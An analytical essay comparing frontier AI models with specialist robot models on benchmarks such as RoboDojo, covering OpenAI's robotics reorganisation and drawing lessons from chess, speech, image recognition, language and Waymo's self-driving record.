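Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and reported a score of 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test for robots with two arms. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. The simulated tasks fall into five groups, and the overall score is the average of the five group scores. The table compares people with the best specialist robot model in each group as of July 2026.

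| Group | Tasks | What it tests | Best specialist | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | The same task with new objects, lighting and clutter | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 8 | Fine movements, such as putting tubes into narrow holes | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long-horizon | 8 | Many steps in a row, such as sorting a set of objects | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 6 | Remembering, for example, an object that has gone out of sight | 12.1% | 74.3% |
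| Open | 8 | Instructions that were not in the training data | 1.7% | 79.8% |

The best of 30 specialist models succeeded 8.8% of the time overall. Human experts, who controlled the simulated arms with virtual-reality equipment, succeeded 76.0% of the time. They had more than 1,000 hours of practice and had helped make the training data.

The specialists' scores are very low considering how much help they got. Except in the open group, they trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, or about 35 minutes of recordings. Generalist needed only about an hour of robot data to reach 99% on the tasks it chose for GEN-1. Many specialists also relied on familiar surroundings. The overall leader averaged 22 points out of 100 in the standard scene, but 1.6 when the testers changed the objects, background, lighting and clutter. MolmoAct2, the successor to the model that scored 86% on LIBERO, succeeded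 0.4% of the time on RoboDojo.

Fable 5.2 scored more than seven times as high as July's best specialist model and came fairly close to the human experts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports these results for other general models: 39.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, which was only about ten weeks older than Fable 5.2.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, with each model at its highest effort setting, which allows the most time for reasoning. According to Anthropic's announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the general models all ran on the same harness, the software that connects a model to the robot. A harness built by Anthropic may suit Claude better than Astra, and Robocurve's bottle test shows how much a harness can affect results.

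Chen and colleagues count a result as verified only if the developers also release the model they tested, so that others can repeat the test. Anthropic sells access to Claude but does not release its models, so it can't meet this requirement.

According to the announcement, Fable 5.2 beat "most" AI systems built to control robots, which suggests that at least one of these specialist systems did better. If so, the top specialist score rose from 8.8% to over 64.9% in four months, and specialist systems have improved as sharply as general models.

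Anthropic's score covers only the simulated tasks. On the 18 real ones, the best specialist model in July was Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which succeeded in 12.8% of 180 trials, while people controlling the same robots succeeded every time. RoboDojo lets companies test a model on its real robots over the internet without releasing the model, so Anthropic could test Fable 5.2 there. So far Anthropic has published a video, which doesn't show how many attempts failed. In it, Fable 5.2 controls real robots as they solve a puzzle cube, draw a picture and unscrew a bottle cap, a task that Spirit AI's robots still had difficulty with in September.

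### Two other simulated tests

Nvidia tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated manipulation tasks. In one version Astra worked in a continuous Codex session, and in the other it issued commands directly. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports these figures:

| Controller | Success | Average time per response | AI cost per successful task |
|---|---|---|---|
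| Astra in a Codex session | 74.8% | – | $36.40 |
| Astra, direct commands | 66.3% | 18.56 seconds | $1.96 |
| Best specialist on the public leaderboard | 51.0% | – | – |
| Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | Milliseconds | – |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | Milliseconds | – |

Nvidia did not run the 51.0% specialist itself, so that comparison is less exact than the others. The test also puts specialists at a disadvantage, because they learn from recordings of real robots but are tested on simulated images and physics. Astra had no extra training on robot data for the test. The Codex session raised Astra's success rate by 8.5 percentage points but made each success more than 18 times as expensive.

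At 18.56 seconds per response, Astra would be useless in an emergency. A glass that slips off a worktop 90 centimetres high reaches the floor in:

√(2 × 0.9 / 9.8) ≈ 0.43 seconds

A falling object would hit the floor more than 18 seconds before the model responded. A simulator can pause while the model computes its response, which is one reason high scores in simulation may not carry over to a real kitchen.

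On 25 November, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a test in which models wrote code to direct a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. A separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model got five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before it was tested in rooms with a new layout and lighting.

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released a week earlier, came first with 71.0 points out of 100, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 57.5. Their predecessors from early September, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, scored 46.1 and 29.1. These results are the nearest thing to an independent check on Anthropic's claims, and they confirm that Fable 5.2 is much better with robots than Fable 5.1.

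The points include partial credit; GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine models found their way around a warehouse perfectly. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them put any laundry into the washing machine. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish even though they had been warned that it was fragile.

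This pattern is consistent with Moravec's observation, since the models handled planning and navigation easily but had great difficulty with grasping. The ranking covers only language models, though, so it doesn't show whether a person could have used the same simulated hands to load the dishwasher.

### OpenAI closes its second robotics team

On 13 November, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its robotics team. The company had formed the team in 2024, four years after closing its first one. The robotics researchers now belong to the main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to Infobae's summary of the *Fortune* report, *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). The hardware and applied robotics staff joined the product organisation under Greg Brockman, the president.

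OpenAI told *Fortune* that early in 2026 its researchers had expected robots to build on video models such as its Sora, which must capture some of how the physical world works to make realistic video. They then found that general models such as Astra could control robots directly. OpenAI said it had reorganised for this reason, and described the change as a commitment to robotics, not a retreat.

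OpenAI also had financial reasons for the closure. It reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and is preparing for a possible stock-market listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked staff to give up "side quests", and it has already dropped Sora. The closure alone is therefore weak evidence that Astra has made a robotics team unnecessary. But OpenAI kept the hardware staff and is still developing a humanoid, which Altman hopes to show in 2027. This makes its explanation more believable than if it had left robotics altogether.

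*Fortune* found OpenAI's booth at the conference empty. ChinaTalk reports that Fable 5.2 came out on the opening day, and that speakers and graduate students joked darkly that Astra would put them out of work. ChinaTalk's writers thought that "the robots still suck". They saw real progress in test scores, hardware and data since the previous year's conference, but thought only an expert would notice it.

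Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, took the closure to mean that OpenAI no longer considers robotics a special problem. He still expects robots to need small specialist models on board, because frontier models are slow and depend on a constant connection.

Two company founders defended the specialists. Russ Tedrake, who runs Walden Robotics and teaches at MIT, said robotics companies have experience with robots working in factories and other real-world settings, which AI laboratories lack. Pete Florence, chief executive of Generalist, said it was unclear whether any current model would dominate robotics in the long run. Both have a commercial interest in the question, though Tedrake's point about experience is hard to dispute.

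### The case that general models will overtake specialists

*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, made this case on 17 August, less than three weeks before Astra came out. Robot makers mostly use small language models to interpret instructions and identify objects. Those models already do that well enough, so a better frontier model doesn't usually produce a better robot. But a sufficiently capable frontier model could control the robot itself, or greatly improve the way developers train robot models. Either would bypass the current method of collecting more recordings. Forecasts based on that method, such as Sartor and Thompson's curves, would then be too pessimistic.

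Robocurve's jump from 5% to 95% is the kind of sudden improvement that FAI had in mind. When Fable 5.2 came out, Alex Albert of Anthropic wrote more broadly that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too". The bitter lesson is AI researchers' name for a pattern in which general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on specialist knowledge. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that a single large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement.

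A related argument is that robots will improve very quickly once they have basic manual skills. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, points out in the Hindustan Times that AI models can already plan complex tasks, so they can combine individual movements as soon as a robot can perform them reliably. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. His forecast depends on reliable movement, which robots have always lacked.

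General models may also speed up robotics research without controlling the robots themselves. Understanding Robots expects roboticists to use Astra to generate simulated environments and training data. OpenAI's coding tool helped to develop new controls that cut the time for Robocurve's bottle task by three-quarters. Claude's work on the four-legged robot suggests that these models can also do much of the tedious work of getting cameras and sensors running, although the people it competed against were beginners.

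Specialist models are also becoming more general. In August, Generalist and another start-up, Skild, showed models that could do a task after seeing a human do it once. GEN-1.5 also removed the paper from a covered bowl without being told to. Florence said he had worried for years that such flexibility came only from the language-model part of the system, but these results convinced him that the physical data was contributing too. Small models trained partly on physical data might therefore become general enough before large ones become fast enough.

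### Speed, reliability and hands

Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, said that Astra had shocked people in robotics but was "not very useful" yet. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought it could not take over everything because it was too slow and reacted too poorly to sudden changes. Faster service will help somewhat. Anthropic sells a mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, and the same speed-up would cut Astra's 18.56 seconds to about seven.

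Developers can avoid much of this delay by having a large model plan while a small model moves the arm, an arrangement many robots already use. A better planner would improve those robots immediately. But the small model would still have to handle contact and grip, and for that it would need robot data and perhaps touch sensors. Frontier models would solve the whole problem only if they could also control those movements quickly enough.

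Making a robot do something once is much easier than making it do the same thing hundreds of times a day for years, according to the Hindustan Times. Showing that a robot fails less than 0.1% of the time would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. At the speed and cost of Robocurve's bottle test, those trials would require 200 hours of robot time and about $38,000 in AI processing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and a robot maker that switched to the new version would have to repeat the trials.

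Hardware may be a further limit. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even extremely capable AI would not quickly produce robots that can do everything people do. New robot software would still need physical trials. Better hands would also take time, because engineers would have to build new sensors and artificial muscles and test whether they survive a month of hard use. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, for example, can carry only 4 kilograms, while an average man can lift at least 20 in each hand. One roboticist told ChinaTalk in 2025 that a perfect robot brain would be only about a fifth of what robots need to make a difference in the world.

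A reader of the Inference Magazine article replied that a sufficiently capable AI could pilot existing robots, as human teleoperators do. RoboDojo's results on real robots are good evidence for this. People completed all 18 tasks with the same arms that π0.5 could rarely use successfully, so better software could achieve a great deal without new hardware. However, RoboDojo's operators each had more than 1,500 hours of practice, so the results don't support the reader's further claim that people learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours. The tasks also suited the arms, and no software can make a hand lift 20 kilograms if its motors are too weak.

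### How much robot data the general models have had

General models seem to let computing power produce robot skills without a huge collection of robot recordings. By late 2026 this had partly happened, since Astra and Fable 5.2 could do many simulated tasks that nobody had specially trained them to do. Their performance is some of the best evidence so far for Moravec's view, although the computing power it required costs far more than the home computers he had in mind.

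The strength of the evidence depends on the models' training data, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully publishes. Understanding Robots says that some of the tasks Astra has performed were almost certainly absent from its training, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 improved even at robotics tasks on which it had never explicitly trained. Both models could still have trained on other robot tasks. OpenAI had a robotics team for two years before Astra came out, so it could have included robot recordings in Astra's training data.

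Future models will probably learn from much more physical data, since both companies reportedly want a lot of it. Xie Chen, the founder of a Chinese data supplier, told 郑 that demand for accurate teleoperated recordings rose after Astra's release. He sells such data, but his account suggests that robot developers expect to need it even with general models. If a later general model learns to load a dishwasher after training on millions of hours of housework, its success will result as much from the data as from the computing power.

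## How other fields fared on the same hardware

Comparing robotics with other fields can help separate the effects of data and computing power. Computers became cheaper for everyone at about the same time, so if speech programs improved quickly while robots did not, something other than the price of computers must explain the difference.

In the table, a capable program is one that can beat the world chess champion, take dictation, name the main object in a photograph, hold a useful conversation on most subjects, carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, or do simple household chores.

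| Field | Adequate computers affordable | Capable software | Source of data | Length of a trial | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 for IBM, about 2006 for a home user | The same years | Recorded games, later the program's own | Seconds, with thousands running at once | A lost game |
| Speech recognition | About 1992 | 1997 for dictation, about 2016 for casual conversation | Volunteers, later the internet | Under a second | A wrong word |
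| Image recognition | About 2010 | 2012 | Internet photographs with labels added by people | Under a second | A wrong label |
| Language | About 2020, for a few companies | 2022 | The internet | Seconds | Usually a bad answer |
| Driving | Between 1995 and 2007 | 2020, in one city | Human drivers, later driverless cars | As long as the drive | Possibly a death |
| Manipulation | About 2009, by Moravec's figure for simple chores | Not yet | Teleoperation, wearable devices | Seconds or minutes, plus the reset | A broken plate or a burn |

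### Chess, speech, pictures and text

A chess program can generate its own training data. The rules fit on a page, so the program can simulate games that are identical to real ones and determine who won. In 2017 DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules and let it play 44 million games against itself in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second. In 2016 Google's grasping robots took a day to make about 13,000 attempts, while AlphaZero played that many games in about ten seconds.

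Deep Blue also relied on fast trials, though it did not learn this way. It examined about 200 million positions a second, trying out moves on an internal board that had no simulation-to-reality gap. Chess programs also ran on better computers than most AI programs did. Moravec told Hanson in 1998 that earlier chess programs had used supercomputers that manufacturers were testing before shipping them to nuclear weapons laboratories. So the fall in computer prices did not reach every field at the same time.

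Speech programs need recordings of people, which are easy to get. Moravec described Sphinx II, a 1992 Carnegie Mellon program that could recognise several thousand words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers, who were given pizza and ice cream. Volunteers can already speak, and they can read out sentences for which the researchers already have the correct transcripts. Collecting an hour of robot movement, by contrast, requires a robot and a trained operator.

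Practical dictation programs were on sale for home computers by 1997. Transcribing conversation was much harder, and Microsoft did not report matching professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls until 2016. By then speech programs used neural networks and far more computing power.

Image recognition improved suddenly once three conditions were met. Researchers led by Fei-Fei Li had collected millions of photographs from the internet and paid people online to label them. Graphics cards made for video games had become fast enough to train a large neural network. And a few researchers still believed in neural networks, which most of the field had given up on. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained a network on 1.2 million of the photographs in under a week, using two graphics cards. The network's five best guesses left out the right label for 15% of the test pictures,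 compared with 26% for the runner-up in that year's contest.

Most of the text for training language models was online years before anyone could afford to train a model on it. Of the six, language therefore best supports Moravec, although researchers also needed a better network design, which Google published in 2017. Language even answers part of Hanson's objection about fields held back by a lack of knowledge. The Cyc project set out in 1984 to type common sense into a computer by hand, and language models later learned much of the same knowledge from text, using more computing power. In robotics, by contrast, companies were able to train models on half a million hours of hand movements years before anyone had collected that much data.

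### From the desert to the city

Driving ought to be the easiest job in robotics. A car has three main controls, the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, and it should touch nothing except the road. A person driving a car with cameras and sensors also records examples of how the software should drive. Because the person and the software use the same controls, developers don't have to convert the movements of one body into those of another, as they must with recordings of human hands.

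Autonomous driving started early. Moravec judged that 100 MIPS was enough to follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles did. He compared a computer of that speed to a housefly's brain. In 1995 a Navlab car steered itself for 98% of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego while people worked the pedals.

DARPA then held three races for driverless cars. In March 2004, 15 vehicles started a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert. Carnegie Mellon's entry went furthest, getting stuck after 7.4 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's car Stanley won in just under seven hours.

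The best distance had grown about eighteenfold in 19 months. At Moravec's rate of doubling, computing power for a given price grew only about threefold in that time, and a shortage of computers had not held any team back enough to explain the difference. The teams had mostly improved their programs and tested them for months in the desert. Stanford's team also had a person drive its car, Stanley, over safe ground, and the software learned to classify similar ground as safe.

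The race of November 2007 took place on the streets of a disused air base in California. The cars had to obey traffic laws, merge, park and give way to each other and to cars with human drivers, but there were no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Six of the 11 cars finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

Google hired leading members of these teams and started its own project in 2009. Google's founders asked the engineers to get a car to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over, and the cars had completed all ten by the end of 2010. This made it reasonable to think that a product was close, and many people thought so over the next decade.

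| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: self-driving cars for the public within five years | Driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017: robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for rides in San Francisco in 2022; GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
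| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day, within two years of a 2020 start | Just over half a million trips a week in November 2026 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025 |

The forecasters had seen cars drive well for hundreds of miles, but the cars in a taxi service have to drive well for hundreds of millions of miles. Suppose a self-driving car causes a death once every million miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would go 83 years on average before that crash, and would think the car was perfect. But the United States has about one road death per 90 million miles driven, so the car would be about 90 times as dangerous as the average car.

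Testing for such rare failures takes years. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Simulation helped self-driving cars, as did advances in image recognition after 2012, which made it much easier to tell a cyclist from a signpost. So part of the delay came from waiting for better methods. Poor sensors can't explain the delay, because the cars carried lasers, radar and cameras that together detect objects farther away than a person can see.

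### Waymo in 2026

Google's project became Waymo, now owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo launched its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, an institute funded by American car insurers. By the end of October 2026, Waymo operated in 15 American cities (Infobae, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*, 2026). The following month, it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

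Waymo's growth was slow for years and then very fast. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. The company's public figure has hardly changed since, and a spokesperson was still giving "over half a million" on 17 November, according to FutureSearch's *waymo weekly paid rides q4 2026*. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on course for a million a week by the end of 2026, which now looks like another missed forecast.

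Waymo's cars are driving more, but a growing share of their miles are empty. In the third quarter, they drove 18% more miles in California than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of the miles had no passenger, according to state regulator data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

They also needed remote help 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. Goldberg (2025) points out in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that Waymo's human operators guide the cars when something unfamiliar happens. This works because a car can usually stop and wait for help, but a robot that is losing its grip on a glass can't.

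The service is not yet a financial success. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division has other businesses, and Waymo is spending heavily on new cities, so these figures don't show what Waymo earns or loses in an established city.

The safety record is better evidence that the software is capable. By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. On ordinary streets, excluding freeways, the comparison with human drivers in the same areas is:

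| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo raised the human figure in the top row because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment:

3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56 crashes per million miles

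Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower, so the result doesn't depend on the adjustment.

The insurers' institute reached a similar conclusion. Its researchers read reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The count rests on only 64 crashes, and the results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven little. The mileage also came from Waymo, since no other company publishes it.

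Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, thinks overall figures can serve as publicity and distract from unusual failures. It also cites critics who object that the average human-driven car is older and has worse equipment, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Better equipment could explain some of the difference, but a passenger who chooses a Waymo over an ordinary car still benefits from it.

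Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo has driven too few miles to give a separate figure for fatal crashes. It has driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count it.

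The unusual failures Koopman described are still occurring. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo also recalled the cars over how they respond to police officers directing traffic.

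School buses have been harder for Waymo. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on. The company updated the software in late 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after that update, although Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. A child can learn this rule from one sentence, but Waymo's cars were still breaking it after well over 100 million miles of driving.

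Self-driving cars arrived 25 years after a 100 MIPS computer could follow a road, or 13 years after the 2007 race. The hardware for person-sized robots that do simple chores has existed for 17 years, and the robots have not yet arrived. Compared with self-driving cars, they are not unusually late for machines that have to act in the physical world, and their job is harder than driving.

### How much six fields can prove

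Chess, speech, images and language all had plentiful data, fast trials and errors that did little harm, so we can't tell from their success which of these mattered most. Manipulation has had none of the three. Driving is the most informative case because it had plentiful data but slow trials and dangerous errors. It also had good sensors and few controls, yet it still took more than a decade to succeed after the first convincing demonstrations. This counts against the idea that data alone would have produced capable robots quickly, and suggests that slow trials and dangerous errors can cause a long delay by themselves. But driving is only one case, and methods improved during the same years, so weaker early methods may explain some of the delay.

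The table's dates for adequate hardware are also partly circular. IBM's computer counts as adequate for chess in 1997 because it won that year. Nobody had shown beforehand how much computing power it would take to beat a world champion, and a better program might have won on a slower machine years earlier. Dating adequate hardware from the first success will always make the delay between hardware and success look short. Manipulation has no success to work back from, so its date comes from Moravec's estimate, and the delay looks long. A fair comparison would need an estimate made in advance for every field.

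The dates depend just as much on what counts as capable. Self-driving cars arrived in 1995 if steering along a highway is enough, and in 2020 if they must carry passengers by themselves in one city. If they must drive anywhere in any weather, they have not arrived, according to IIHS. The date for speech recognition shifts by almost 20 years depending on whether the speaker is dictating or chatting.

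Such a table also tends to leave out failures, because people remember fields where computers succeeded, such as chess and speech recognition. Seismologists have had the same cheap computers and still can't predict the date of a large earthquake, and economists still miss most recessions. Neither field usually appears in accounts of how AI followed computing power. Large earthquakes and recessions are rare, and nobody can stage one as an experiment, so these two failures are consistent with the explanations based on scarce data and slow trials. These events may also be unpredictable by any method, in which case the failures aren't evidence about computers.

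### Laboratories, programs and proofs

The four explanations for slow robots make different predictions about other kinds of work.

| If robots mainly lacked | Laboratory science should advance | Programming and mathematics should advance |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Quickly, once models are large enough | Quickly, for the same reason |
| Data | Quickly where public archives exist, slowly elsewhere | Quickly, because people have published so much code and so many proofs |
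| Fast trials | Slowly wherever an experiment takes weeks | Quickly wherever a computer can check the answer |
| Methods and senses | Slowly where instruments miss what matters | Quickly, because text contains most of the problem |

All four predict fast progress in programming and mathematics, so success there can't decide between them.

The results of 2026 fit the prediction. In February Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude had written a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and could compile Linux, an operating system. The work cost about $20,000. The copies could run thousands of test programs and compare their results with those of an established compiler, so they found most mistakes within minutes, and their mistakes did no damage. The compiler passed nearly all the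 tests but produced slow code.

In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, confirmed the result. People first had to decide what Erdős's loosely worded question meant, which no proof checker can do. If slow trials held robotics back, even work done entirely on computers should progress less on questions that only people can settle, such as whether a theorem is interesting or whether customers will like a product.

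Laboratory science is a better test because the predictions differ. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on about 170,000 known structures. Working out one structure in a laboratory can take months or years, but scientists had been depositing their results in a public archive since 1971, so the model's developers did not have to wait for the experiments. This case favours the view that data matters most, and it shows that slow trials are not much of an obstacle once other people have done them and saved the results.

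Drug development has no comparable archive on the most important question, whether a new drug will help patients. Companies publish only some of their results, patients differ, and a trial can take years. If AI models learned to predict trial outcomes well without data from many new trials, that would be strong evidence against the view that slow trials hold a field back. If they quickly designed promising molecules that still failed in patients about as often as before, that would support the view.
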